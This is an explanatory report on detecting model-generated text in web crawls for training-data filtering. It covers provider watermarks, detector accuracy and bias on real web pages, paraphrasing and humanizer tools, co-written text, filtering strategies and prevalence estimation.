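As of December 2026, Anthropic has the broadest published commitment to marking generated text. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with text watermarks, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic applies the marks worldwide, including to text that customers generate through cloud partners. The watermark may be unreliable for six older models if a customer changes the settings that control how the model picks words.

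Search Engine Journal reports that Google marks text from the Gemini app and website. OpenAI said on October 5 that it would start marking ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks. Elsewhere, developers using its API can turn on the watermark for some models, but it is off by default. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology "with significant limitations". Meta and Microsoft also signed the EU code, but Search Engine Journal had found no specific text-marking policy from either company by mid-August.

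Few people can test for these marks. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and for selected businesses that need to check their own Claude output. Business Today's *OpenAI plans to watermark ChatGPT and Codex text output in EU* reports that OpenAI is giving access only to approved researchers and expert organisations. Google's detector still had a waitlist in spring 2026, according to the newsletter writer mvidmar. None of these arrangements is meant for a rival developer that needs to filter two billion pages of training data.

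Access to detectors may widen. The blogger Sean Goedecke reads the EU rules as eventually requiring AI companies to offer every EU citizen a free check, though checking one essay is a much smaller task than checking a crawl. A study that the European Commission (2026) published in May lists interoperability among the legal requirements, and defines it as whether one detection approach can feasibly work for all providers and technologies. Providers use separate keys and methods, so this interoperability doesn't exist yet. Companies also have reason to be cautious about opening their detectors. Dathathri and colleagues list spoofing among the known attacks on watermarks, and someone who could forge a watermark could get human-written pages removed from other people's training data.

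A company can test a web crawl for its own watermark and remove the marked text, as Venugopal and colleagues proposed in 2011. This could stop a model from learning directly from the output of the company's earlier models, but not from that of competitors' models. Text from open models may also go undetected, because anyone who runs one on their own computer can leave the watermark out.

The largest gap in watermarking is the text already online, because Claude's output from before August 2026 and ChatGPT's from before October carry no watermark, and nobody can add one to published pages. Even for new text, a developer would miss 60% of generated pages if its keys covered half of them and its tests caught 80% of that half.

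## How accurate detectors are on real web pages

For unmarked pages already online, developers have to rely mostly on detectors that analyze the text itself. The best detectors had error rates close to zero in several tests, but those tests mostly used clean passages of known origin. A web crawl also contains product listings, legal notices and pages that mix two languages.

### Benchmark scores

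For *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) collected 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020: novels, news, blogs, résumés and reviews. They had four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, write counterparts with similar content and length. At a cut-off of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the commercial detector Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the generated ones, depending on the model. GPTZero, a competitor, flagged 0.7% of the human passages and missed 0.3% to 2.9% of the generated ones. A free classifier trained on the output of GPT-2 flagged 95% of the human passages.

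Other tests of commercial detectors gave similar results. The research group Epoch AI tested three on blogs, fiction and scientific writing. According to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%. Each detector missed at most 0.7% of the text that models wrote from simple prompts. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that Pangram 4.1 had no false positives and detected 96.7% of fully generated documents.

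These samples are small compared with a crawl. A detector that wrongly flags 0.15% of human texts would still have a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none in a sample of 1,992. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no false positives among 200 human texts, which by the same reasoning only rules out rates above about 1.5%. Half of Jabarian and Imas's human passages come from novels published before 2000, which are very different from typical web pages.

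The choice of cut-off can also make a detector look more accurate than it is. When Jabarian and Imas tuned Originality.ai's cut-off separately for each genre, on the same passages they used to test it, it missed no more than 4.5% of any model's text in any genre. With a fixed cut-off of 0.5, it missed 37% of the text from Claude Opus 4. Someone filtering a crawl can't tune the cut-off this way because they don't know which pages are model-generated.

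Some benchmarks are also easier than they look. *Contamination in Generated Text Detection Benchmarks* (Dingfelder and Riess, 2025) reports simple giveaways in 98.5% of the Claude text in DetectRL, a popular benchmark. Most of these texts opened with a phrase such as "Here is", and others were refusals. Detectors trained on this data learned to rely on such phrases, which a web publisher would usually delete.

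Overlap with the training data has a similar effect. Visokay and colleagues tested the open Pangram model, a version of EditLens that anyone can run for free. It detected 90% of fully generated English text across their benchmarks, but 72.5% when they excluded the collection it had been trained on. On RAID, a large public benchmark made mostly with models from around 2023, it detected 72.0%, and the perplexity-based detector Binoculars detected 72.7%.

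### Pages from before chatbots

The strongest test of false positives uses web pages from before model-generated text was common. Visokay and colleagues took pages from 30 Common Crawl snapshots made between January 2019 and December 2021. Models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 existed then, but few people published their output, so nearly every page that a detector flags as model-generated is a false positive.

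Researchers first set each detector's English cut-off to flag 1% of the human texts in a benchmark. On 1.34 million old English-only pages, the open Pangram model flagged 4.5% and Binoculars 3.0%. On bilingual pages, where Common Crawl had detected English and at least one other language, the open Pangram model flagged 28.5% and Binoculars 2.8%. The open Pangram model's error rate was therefore more than four times its benchmark rate on English-only pages and nearly thirty times that rate on bilingual pages.

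To check that these flags were errors, Visokay and colleagues ran the newer commercial detector, Pangram 4, on a random 20,100 of the old pages in all languages. The open model had flagged 1,593 of them. Pangram 4 flagged two, neither of which the open model had flagged. Its error rate of 0.01% shows that a detector can classify old web pages almost without error. Pangram supplied the credits for these tests but, according to the researchers, did not direct them.

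The 4.5% figure probably overstates the open model's error rate on a typical English-only page, because well-connected sites are heavily overrepresented in the sample. The model flagged 7.9% of pages in the most connected group and 2.7% in the least connected. If English-only pages are spread across the six groups in the same proportions as all pages, the weighted rate is about 3.2% for the open model and about 3.1% for Binoculars. Pew Research Center found a lower rate for the open model, about 1%, but Pew sampled pages and extracted their main text differently. A developer would need to remeasure the error rate after changing the cut-off or the text extraction.

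Testing a detector on old pages doesn't show how often it wrongly flags what people write now. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that, in a test on published research abstracts, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none from 2013–2015 but 14.9% and 8.9%, respectively, of those from 2023–2025. Some of the later authors had probably used a chatbot, and others may have picked up a chatbot's phrasing from what they read, so the flags alone don't show how much of the increase is error. Hard-negative mining on old crawls may also make detectors look unusually accurate on old pages.

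### What a filter would remove

Visokay and colleagues estimate that 32.8% of English-only pages contained generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. In a sample of 1,000 such pages, 328 would be generated or edited and 672 would be human. If the open Pangram model catches 72% of the generated or edited pages and wrongly flags 4.5% of the human ones, it flags 236 and 30 pages respectively, so its precision is 236/266, or 89%. Deleting the flagged pages leaves 92 generated or edited pages and 642 human ones, which reduces the generated or edited share from 32.8% to 12.5%.

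If only 10 of 1,000 pages (1%) are generated or edited, the same filter flags 7 of them and 45 of the 990 human pages, for a precision of 14%. The developer deletes about six human pages for every generated one, and the generated share falls only from 1% to 0.3%. A developer would face roughly this situation when filtering crawls from the first months after ChatGPT's release, or websites whose authors rarely use chatbots.

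The table gives the same calculation for Pangram 4 and for bilingual pages, an estimated 20.2% of which contained generated or edited text. Pangram 4 caught about 87% of the generated texts in RAID. This figure follows from the detector's overlap with the open model in the results of Visokay and colleagues.

| Pages and detector | Generated or edited share before | Precision | Human pages lost | Generated or edited share after |
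|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-only, open Pangram | 32.8% | 89% | 4.5% | 12.5% |
| English-only, open Pangram | 1% | 14% | 4.5% | 0.3% |
| Bilingual, open Pangram | 20.2% | 39% | 28.5% | 9.0% |
| English-only, Pangram 4 | 32.8% | over 99% | 0.01% | 6.0% |
| English-only, Pangram 4 | 1% | 99% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

These calculations use a sensitivity measured on fully generated text, but the prevalence figures also include edited pages. Sensitivity also varies between benchmarks. The open model's lowest sensitivity for English text with any AI involvement was 66%. Using that figure would leave a generated or edited share of about 15% in the first row instead of 12.5%.

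Free detectors can therefore substantially reduce the share of generated text in a recent English crawl, but they can't remove all of it. On older crawls, most of the text they remove is human-written. The commercial detector passes both tests for false positives, and its main weakness is that it misses some generated text.

A developer could try to reduce false positives by deleting only pages that two detectors both flag. On old English and bilingual pages, the open Pangram model and Binoculars made their mistakes almost independently. They flagged 5,278 of the same pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their mistakes were fully independent. If the same holds for English-only pages, requiring both flags would cut the false-positive rate to about 0.14%.

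Binoculars would also let most generated pages through. On RAID, it flagged about 80% of the generated texts that the open Pangram model flagged. In the most recent crawls, it flagged only 8–13% of the pages that the open model flagged. If the open model's precision is near 89%, human pages that it flagged by mistake can explain only a small part of that drop. AI editing may explain more, because Binoculars caught 34% of texts that people had written together with a model, while the open Pangram model caught 94%. The drop shows how poorly a benchmark can predict sensitivity on the web, where nobody knows for certain which pages are generated.

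Some detectors can label a page "mixed" as well as "AI" or "human", so the developer has to decide whether to delete the "mixed" pages. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on college application essays from before ChatGPT. Both had very low false-positive rates when only "AI" verdicts counted as false positives, and higher rates when "mixed" verdicts counted too. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" verdicts and less confident verdicts were both included. Pangram 4's total of two errors on the old crawls already includes any "mixed" verdicts.

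### Whose writing is lost

Detectors remove human pages unevenly, and different detectors remove different pages, as these results from the old crawls show. The unevenness matters even if losing 4.5% of human pages may seem minor to a developer whose quality filter, like Hugging Face's, discards far more.

| Human pages | Flagged by open Pangram | Flagged by Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| All English-only | 4.5% | 3.0% |
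| .com | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| .gov | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| .edu | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 500–900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| Most connected sites | 7.9% | 3.8% |
| Least connected sites | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Bilingual | 28.5% | 2.8% |

The open Pangram model's false flags cluster on particular websites. Visokay and colleagues suggest that it reacts more to site templates, the text a site repeats from page to page, than to the writing itself. A filter could then remove most of one site and none of another. If the removed site is the only good source on its subject, this damages a corpus more than scattered losses would. Template errors are easier to correct than most. A developer could run the detector on a site's pages from before 2022 and, if it flags many of them, ignore its flags on that site's later pages.

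The high false positive rate on bilingual pages may instead come from applying an English cut-off to text in other languages. Common Crawl's language labels can pick up menus and footers, so a German article with an English menu can count as bilingual. Visokay and colleagues scored all bilingual pages with the cut-off they had set for English. A separate cut-off might remove much of the error, but the English one would delete more than a quarter of the human-written pages in this group, which makes up a quarter of the eligible web.

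Detectors are also likely to mistake formal human prose for model-generated text. Binoculars flagged government and university pages more often than commercial ones, which fits its reliance on predictable wording, though short pages could also contribute. Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026), in *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*, argue that classifiers often mistake objective, encyclopedic human writing for a model's. Their explanation rests on selected examples that a classifier got wrong, so it is better evidence of how such errors arise than of how common they are. Many quality filters score Wikipedia-style text highly, so a corpus builder could delete pages that another step of the pipeline had ranked near the top.

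The best-known bias in detectors is against people writing in a second language, as in Liang's test of essays by non-native speakers. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* reports a similar result and says that OpenAI held back a detection tool partly over concerns about its effect on groups such as second-language writers. The detectors Liang tested are old, so their error rate is weak evidence about Pangram 4. But Jabarian and Imas broke down their results only by genre, length and model, not by the writer's first language, and their sample may contain few second-language writers. A low average error rate therefore doesn't rule out a much higher one for this group.

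When a filter with such bias removes pages from a training corpus, the next model is trained on less of the English that second-language writers use and less about the places and subjects they cover. Unlike someone falsely accused of cheating, the writer of a removed page may never know about it.

### What gets through

Short text gives a detector little evidence. Visokay and colleagues scored only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, about 80 English words, and 42% of Common Crawl's captures were too short or had no readable text. Many of these pages would be left out of a pretraining corpus anyway, but reviews and forum replies can be useful. When Jabarian and Imas tested detectors on passages of under 50 words, Pangram still separated human from generated text well, with an area under the ROC curve of at least 96% for every genre and model. GPTZero's fell as low as 78%, and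 Originality.ai returned no score for some of the passages.

The free detectors miss most generated text in languages other than English. On a benchmark of eight such languages, the open Pangram model caught 36.3% and Binoculars 15.1%. Pangram 4 caught 70.8% of the same texts, so they contain detectable signs of generation that the free detectors miss. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 17.0% of pages with no English contained generated or edited text in August 2026. If the open model caught 36.3% of those pages, filtering with it would reduce that share only to about 11.5%, even with no false positives. Its real performance is uncertain in many languages, because more than half of the non-English pages in the sample were in languages that the calibration data didn't cover.

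New models mainly cause problems for detectors that aren't retrained. Morloher and colleagues trained classifiers on text from older models, including GPT-2 and ChatGPT, then tested them on news articles by Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, cut to about 150 words. One classifier caught nearly all the generated articles but also flagged 43% of the human-written ones. Another, trained on more varied examples, flagged one of 1,199 human-written articles but caught only 48% of the generated ones. Commercial detectors have kept up better. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Pangram and GPTZero caught every text from three recently released models.

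Even a fairly recent detector can do poorly on technical writing. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested detectors on mathematical passages from frontier models at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. EditLens caught 24.5% of the prose and did poorly on proofs. Proofs allow little freedom in wording, and much of their text is notation. Developers value mathematical text highly, so these misses matter more than the amount of such text on the web suggests.

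A base model, one that has finished pretraining but not fine-tuning, may be even harder to detect. It continues text in the style of its training corpus, without the patterns that fine-tuning adds. Morloher and colleagues found that classifiers relied partly on one such pattern, the calls to action that chat models often add. A detector that depends on these patterns will find fewer of them in a base model's output. Perplexity-based detectors also lose much of their signal if the software generating the text doesn't favour likely words. Most people who publish generated text use chatbots, so base models probably account for little of the generated web, but a spammer who wanted to avoid filters could choose one.

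### The cost of scoring a crawl

Visokay and colleagues ran the open Pangram model at 30.1 texts per second and Binoculars at 10.6, but don't say what type of GPU they used or how many produced those speeds. If each figure is for one GPU, the open Pangram model would need about 14,700 GPU-hours for the 1.59 billion eligible pages in an average crawl. Binoculars would need about 25,000 for the English and bilingual pages alone.

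For comparison, Hugging Face spent 6,000 hours on Nvidia H100 GPUs to score all of FineWeb for educational value, an average of about 63 hours for each of its 96 crawls. The difference is partly because Hugging Face had already removed duplicates and low-quality pages. The Olmo 3 developers had 9.7 billion documents left from 104 crawls after similar steps. Scoring those would take about 90,000 GPU-hours with the open Pangram model, 15 times as many as Hugging Face used, and about 254,000 with Binoculars. These figures are rough because document lengths and hardware differ.

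A large developer can afford the computation. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, running the open Pangram model on one full crawl would cost about $29,000. Pangram's commercial service is more accurate but far more expensive. Jabarian and Imas found that it charged an average of 2.27 cents per passage across their six genres in 2025. At that price, 1.59 billion pages would cost about $36 million, although a developer buying at this scale would presumably negotiate a lower price.

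Running the free detector first would cost less. The open Pangram model flags about 27% of pages in a recent English-only crawl, and the developer could pay to have Pangram 4 check only those. In tests by Visokay and colleagues, Pangram 4 confirmed none of the open model's 1,593 false flags, and the two detectors together caught 69% of the generated texts in RAID. Compared with running Pangram 4 on every page, the combination would cost about a quarter as much and still keep nearly all the human pages, but 13% of what remained would be generated or edited, instead of 6%.

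## What happens with paraphrased, edited and mixed text

Most tests of detectors use text that nobody edited after a person or model wrote it, but text on web pages has often been changed. A publisher may translate a chatbot's answer, shorten it or run it through a "humanizer", a commercial tool that rewrites generated text so that detectors classify it as human writing. Rewording can make a detector miss generated text. Someone may also write a page and ask a chatbot to polish it, which can make a detector flag the page as generated.

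### Why rewording weakens the evidence

In 2023, Krishna and colleagues built a paraphrasing model called DIPPER and used it to reword generated text. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) recounts that DetectGPT's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 4.6%.

DetectGPT, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars all depend on generated text favouring likely words. In the earlier example of a 100-word generated text, the log-probabilities added up to 25 more than random draws would on average, which gave a Fast-DetectGPT score of 3. If a rewrite replaces 40 of the words with ones no more likely than random draws, the excess falls to 15 and the score to 1.8. The new words also change the context for the remaining words, which can make them less predictable too.

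Watermarks are fragile for a different reason. The detector rebuilds each green list from the preceding tokens, so a changed token spoils the count at its own position and at every later position whose list depends on it. If rewording changes a share *r* of the tokens at random, and each list depends on the previous *h* tokens, the share of positions that still carry the watermark is

$$(1-r)^{h+1}$$

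With a fifth of the tokens changed, this is 64% for *h* = 1 and 33% for *h* = 4. In the earlier 100-token example, the rewording would lower *z* from about 12 to about 8 for *h* = 1 and about 4 for *h* = 4. Edits close together do less damage. Rijo's report on textGrain shows that a weaker watermark can lose most of its usefulness at this level of editing.

A trained classifier can use patterns that run through a whole text, such as typical sentence openings, so replacing single words leaves much of its evidence in place. A complete rewrite removes those patterns but adds the rewriter's own, which the classifier may also detect if the rewriter is another language model.

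In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) compared nine detectors on text mostly from older models. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of unaltered human text. The table shows the share of generated texts that each of five detectors caught.

| Detector | Type | Unaltered | Paraphrased by DIPPER | Some words replaced by synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | Token probabilities | 74% | 68% | 30% |
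| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | Token probabilities | 69% | 59% | 22% |
| Average log-likelihood | Token probabilities | 21% | 6% | 9% |
| RADAR | Trained classifier | 24% | 21% | 16% |
| RoBERTa | Trained classifier | 23% | 19% | 17% |

Replacing words with synonyms reduced Binoculars' detections by more than half and those of the two classifiers by a quarter to a third. Binoculars still detected more than either classifier because it had detected far more before the substitution.

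The paraphraser DIPPER weakens detectors much less here than it weakened DetectGPT in 2023. For Binoculars, the area under the ROC curve rose from 85.4% to 93.5%, while the share of generated texts caught at the strict threshold fell. Both can happen because DIPPER leaves traces of its own. Generated texts that had looked human got scores more typical of generated text, which raised the area, but the scores also bunched together, so fewer texts passed the threshold.

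The rise in area is also partly an artefact of comparing paraphrased generated text with unaltered human text. The detectors that Shill and Nandi tested were partly recognising the alteration itself, and none of the apparent gains was significant when both kinds of text were altered in the same way.

### Matching text against a provider's log

Krishna and colleagues also proposed a defence that depends on meaning more than on exact wording. The company running a model stores everything the model generates. To check a text, it searches the store for an output with nearly the same meaning. This can catch paraphrases because a useful paraphrase has to preserve the meaning of the original. With a store of 15 million generations, the method detected 80–97% of the paraphrased texts at a false-positive rate of 1%.

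A store that covered a popular chatbot would be far larger and would produce more false matches. If every stored answer has the same small, independent chance of resembling a given human page, a 1% false-positive rate with 15 million answers implies a chance of about 1 in 1.5 billion per answer. With 15 billion answers and the same similarity threshold, a human page would have ten false matches on average, and the search would wrongly flag almost every human page. The company would have to require closer matches and would then miss more paraphrases. Real answers overlap a great deal, so the problem would be smaller than this calculation suggests, but a false-positive rate measured on 15 million answers is still a poor guide to the rate for a store a thousand times larger.

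A match also doesn't show who wrote the text first. If someone pastes a draft into a chatbot for proofreading and then publishes the corrected version, the page will match the log almost perfectly, even though the person wrote most of the words.

For a developer filtering a crawl, the biggest obstacle is probably access to providers' logs. Every large provider would have to keep its users' conversations, with the privacy risks that Dathathri and colleagues describe, and let a competitor search them. Models that people run on their own computers have no central log. The method is more realistic for a company that wants to keep its own model's answers out of its next corpus. If the company kept its old answers, it could also find those generated before it began watermarking, which a watermark detector can't do.

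### Commercial rewriting tools

Tests of humanizers have given sharply different results. In 2025, Jabarian and Imas ran generated passages through a humanizer called StealthGPT. The detector Pangram still missed few of them, but GPTZero and Originality.ai were vulnerable.

A year later, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, by Jonathan Karr and colleagues, tested a different tool, Undetectable AI. They took 642 published abstracts and had Gemini 3 Flash refine each one in two ways and write a new one from the article. Before Undetectable AI humanized the model's versions, Pangram missed 13.5% to 19.4% of them, depending on when the original abstracts were published, and GPTZero missed 38.4% to 44.2%. Afterwards, both missed at least 96%.

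A public leaderboard from October 2026 suggests that StealthGPT is more effective than Undetectable AI at evading detection. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) reports the average score that seven commercial detectors gave each tool's output, where 0 means generated and 1 means human. StealthGPT averaged 0.60 and Undetectable AI 0.13.

The three tests used different kinds of text, settings and detector versions, any of which could explain the reversal. Karr and colleagues used Pangram 3.2. According to *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), the next version, released in May 2026, was better at catching humanized text. Rajendhran and colleagues found that Pangram 4's detection rate fell by only 4.9 percentage points on average across humanized and deliberately altered texts. A detector without such training can do much worse. The new probability-based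 method in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* caught 87%, 69% and 46% of humanized drafts in three tests, at a false-positive rate of 5%.

A result for one detector and one tool can go out of date when either is updated. But corpus builders have an advantage over a teacher marking an essay, because an archived page stays the same and they can rescan it with each new detector until training begins.

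Humanized text may also be worse training data than the text it replaces. Wang and colleagues checked whether numbers, names and quoted phrases survived rewriting by 11 commercial tools. Each tool changed or dropped at least one of these in 35–65% of the documents that contained any. Many of the quoted phrases were only sample wordings, but the range for numbers and names alone was 11–58%. A filter that misses humanized pages therefore keeps text with a higher risk of factual errors. Karr and colleagues also found that humanizing lengthened abstracts from 180 to 229 words on average and made their vocabulary less varied.

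Ordinary rewording does less damage to detection than rewording meant to fool a detector, and most publishers who reword generated text probably aren't trying to fool one. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), light rewriting of ChatGPT answers by a small model didn't make them harder to detect. Heavier rewriting hid them only partly, with areas under the ROC curve of at least 85.7% on one of the two datasets. *ARB* (2026) cites a test in which researchers translated, summarised or paraphrased ChatGPT's answers. Trained classifiers that had been almost perfect lost 12–13 percentage points of balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on human and generated text. That loss matters for filtering a web crawl because people often use chatbots to translate and summarise.

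### Human writing that a model polished

The experiment with abstracts also produced the opposite error. In one condition, Gemini refined the published abstract with no other input, so the findings and argument still came from the researchers. This table shows how often the detectors flagged the refined abstracts.

| Abstracts | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2015, original | 0% | 0% |
| 2013–2015, refined | 64.4% | 37.6% |
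| 2023–2025, original | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| 2023–2025, refined | 80.1% | 48.5% |

Karr and colleagues describe this as light editing, but the prompt asked Gemini to make at least some changes, improve the prose and make it sound more human, so the model may have done much more than correct grammar. Rajendhran and colleagues tested something closer to proofreading. Pangram 4 flagged 54.6% of student essays after a language model had made minor corrections, and 94.3% after a rewrite that kept the content.

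Whether these flags are mistakes depends on the filter's purpose. A linguist would welcome them, but a developer worried about many pages repeating one model's factual errors has much less reason to drop these abstracts, because their findings came from people.

Probability-based detectors tend to miss edited text. Wang and colleagues cite results from *ARB* in which Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars caught 91–94% of directly generated text but only 15–31% of human text that a model had rewritten. In their own test, 2026 models rewrote human passages in an exaggerated chatbot style. More often than not, both detectors gave human passages higher machine-text scores than the rewrites (areas under the ROC curve of 37% and 39%). The choice between Pangram and Binoculars therefore also affects how many edited pages stay in the corpus, even if the developer doesn't intend it.

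Web text can contain invisible characters, which can cause detectors to flag human writing. Shill and Nandi found that inserting them made a simple likelihood detector flag 98% of human documents at a threshold meant to flag 1%. Removing the characters before scoring brought the rate back to 1%, so this is an easy cleaning step for any corpus. The effect of translation is harder to undo. The classifier RADAR flagged 37% of human documents that had been machine-translated into another language and back. A page that a person wrote in one language and a program translated into another could also be flagged.

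### Telling edited text from generated text

A developer who wants to keep edited pages and remove generated ones will find them harder to tell apart as editing gets heavier. In *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, the area under the ROC curve fell gradually between untouched and heavily edited drafts. It was 88.1% at an edit ratio of 20–40% and 82.3% at 40–60%.

Detectors built for the task do better. *MixDetect* sorted texts into human, edited and generated with a macro-F1 of 91.6. Shan and colleagues found that simple measures of style, such as variety of vocabulary, were much better than neural detectors at separating edited text from generated text, but much worse at detecting that any editing had taken place. Combining the two substantially improved the results.

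General-purpose models can also attribute a text's wording and ideas separately. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Gemini 4 Carbon correctly attributed the prose in 97.3% of fully generated documents. When a model had put human ideas into words, Gemini correctly attributed the prose in 81.3% of documents and the ideas in 98.0%. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 was right about the prose in only 52.3% of these mixed cases. Running a frontier model on every page of a crawl would be expensive, so such models are more useful for checking a sample of a cheaper detector's decisions.

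### Text that people and models write together

Many benchmarks create mixed text by having a model rewrite a finished human draft. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues, 2026) instead recorded people writing with a model's help. For its dataset, AITDNA, 99 participants wrote essays and scientific texts in an editor that logged every change. They wrote some texts alone. For others, they could ask a model to continue the text or revise a passage, then accept or reject the result. The researchers kept 362 texts, averaging 459 words.

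Visokay and colleagues ran detectors on 258 of the co-written texts mentioned earlier, in which the median share of model-written tokens was 77%. The open Pangram model flagged 94.2% of these texts, and Binoculars flagged 34.1%. Binoculars flagged fewer than half of the texts that were more than three-quarters generated, while the Pangram models flagged at least a quarter of those that were less than a quarter generated. Neither detector's verdict is therefore a reliable sign that a model wrote most of a document.

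A detector's setup can matter as much as its method. Dycke and colleagues ran Binoculars with a small Gemma model instead of the usual Falcon pair, and counted a text as generated if a model had produced at least half of its tokens. This version flagged every text, including (wrongly) all those below that threshold, whereas Binoculars in another setup missed two-thirds of the co-written texts.

Dycke and colleagues found that single sentences were harder to judge than whole documents. Pangram's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, fell from 93.2 for documents to 85.0 for sentences, and GPTZero's fell from 90.8 to 86.9. When the task was to find sentences that a model had composed and ignore those it had only polished, Pangram scored 25.0 and GPTZero 25.5. Neither detector is built to infer what the writer asked the model to do.

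Some methods try to identify which words in a text came from a model. *MixDetect* scores each word, and its scores had an area under the ROC curve of 88.5% across all the words in its test set. It was less reliable at finding the edited words within a particular text, with an average precision of 67.9%. *Detecting LLM-Generated Tokens in Human–LLM Coauthored Text* (2026) tested token-level detection on 1,445 stories and essays that volunteers had written with suggestions from GPT-3, a model from 2020. Its method outperformed methods that label whole sentences or segments, which is plausible because one sentence can contain words from both the volunteer and GPT-3.

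### Whether structure and ideas survive

A detector that looks at organisation or content might withstand rewording better than one that relies on word choice, but the results so far are mixed. Madler's structural detector barely lost accuracy when models reworded their own blog posts. *StoryScope* (2026) reports a similarly small drop for fiction. A classifier based on narrative choices, such as how explicitly a story states its theme, had a macro-F1 of 95.5, which fell to 93.9 after Gemini edited clichés, overwritten prose and similar faults out of 278 of its own stories. But this was an easy test for a detector of plot and theme, because the editing targeted the surface of the prose.

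*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested a detector based on the sequence of events that a program extracts from a text. The detector did little better than chance even on its best subject, how-to articles, with an area under the curve of 57.7%, and it did worse than chance on scientific abstracts. Paraphrasing changed 87% of the event sequences. The extracted events depended heavily on the choice of verbs, so the sequences partly measured wording, although they were meant to capture something deeper.

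On humanized and deliberately altered text, IdeaLens's detection rate fell by 6.4 percentage points on average, compared with 10.6 for ProseLens, its full-text counterpart. Pangram 4, which also reads the prose, lost less than either. IdeaLens did much worse than the other two on generated student essays that DIPPER had paraphrased, catching 77.6% of them, compared with 97.1% for ProseLens and 95.1% for Pangram 4. Rajendhran and colleagues suspect that DIPPER changes content as well as style.

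IdeaLens has a clearer advantage on human text that a model has reworded. Across ten benchmarks, it flagged 5.6% of these documents, while ProseLens flagged 46.0% and Pangram 52.0%. On this evidence, an idea-based detector would mainly help developers avoid deleting edited human pages, and would do little to help them catch disguised model-generated pages.

### Dropping, cutting or down-weighting

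When a detector flags a mixed document, the developer can drop it, cut the generated passages, or keep all of it but give it less weight in training.

A developer who drops whole documents makes only one decision per page, but still has to choose how much generated text is too much. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* scored books by the share of their passages that Pangram flagged, and treated a share above 25% as substantial. With a cut-off at half of the tokens, scores reported by Dycke and colleagues imply that about 59 of every 100 AITDNA texts were mostly generated. Pangram would drop 57 of those and 6 of the other 41. Up to half of the tokens in each correctly dropped text could still be human writing.

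Cutting only the flagged passages would still lose much of that human writing. Judging from the sentence-level scores, models wrote about 52 of every 100 sentences in AITDNA. Pangram would cut roughly 50 of those, along with 16 of the 48 human sentences. GPTZero would cut about 47 model-written sentences and 9 human ones. The remaining text might also be unusable. Authorship switched 23 times per text on average, or about once every 20 words, so deleting one author's contribution would leave fragments. A model trained on them would learn to write sentences that don't follow from each other.

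The right choice depends on how the page mixes human and generated text. If a human article ends with a generated summary, or a forum thread contains one chatbot answer, the developer can remove that block without damaging the rest. If the two are closely interwoven, the developer can instead leave the generated words in place as context and exclude them from the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. This keeps the text coherent while training the model to predict only the human words, though the method is still affected by the detector's errors in labeling individual sentences and words.

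Down-weighting is easy to add to an existing pipeline. The Olmo 3 developers already repeated their best documents up to seven times, and a detector's score could reduce the number of repeats. Giving every flagged document half its normal weight, instead of removing it, halves both the loss of human text and the removal of generated text, so precision stays the same. The developer gains more by varying the weight with the detector's confidence, giving very little to pages that are almost certainly generated and nearly full weight to doubtful ones. If a detector wrongly flags the only page about an obscure subject, dropping the page removes the subject from the corpus, while keeping it at even a small weight leaves the model some chance to learn it.

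## How much of the web is model-generated

A detector that makes too many mistakes to be used for deleting individual pages may still be useful for estimating how much of a corpus is model-generated. Researchers can correct the estimate if they know how often the detector flags human text and how often it misses model-generated text.

### Correcting the count

Suppose a share π of the pages in a corpus is generated. The detector flags some of these, at a rate equal to its sensitivity (Se), and also flags some human pages. Its specificity (Sp) is one minus its false-positive rate. The total share of pages it flags is therefore

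$$f = Se\,\pi + (1-Sp)(1-\pi)$$

The researcher observes *f* and wants π. Rearranging gives

$$\pi = \frac{f+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}$$

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Its denominator is the difference between the detector's flag rates on generated and human pages. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that if the two rates are equal, the denominator is zero and the flags contain no information about prevalence.

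Suppose a hypothetical detector has a sensitivity of 75% and a false-positive rate of 5%. If it flags 26% of a corpus, the estimated model-generated share is (0.26 − 0.05)/(0.75 − 0.05), or 30%. If it flags 5.7%, the estimate is 1%. The table shows how both estimates change if the true false-positive rate is one percentage point lower or higher than the researcher thinks.

| Share flagged | False-positive rate 4% | False-positive rate 5% | False-positive rate 6% |
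|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 31.0% | 30.0% | 29.0% |
| 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.0% | −0.4% |

The same small error in specificity barely matters for the high estimate but makes the low one useless. Errors in sensitivity change the high estimate more. If the detector actually catches 65% of generated pages, the high estimate rises from 30% to 35%, while the low one rises only from 1% to 1.2%. So specificity is the main worry for crawls from before 2023, and sensitivity is the main worry for recent ones.

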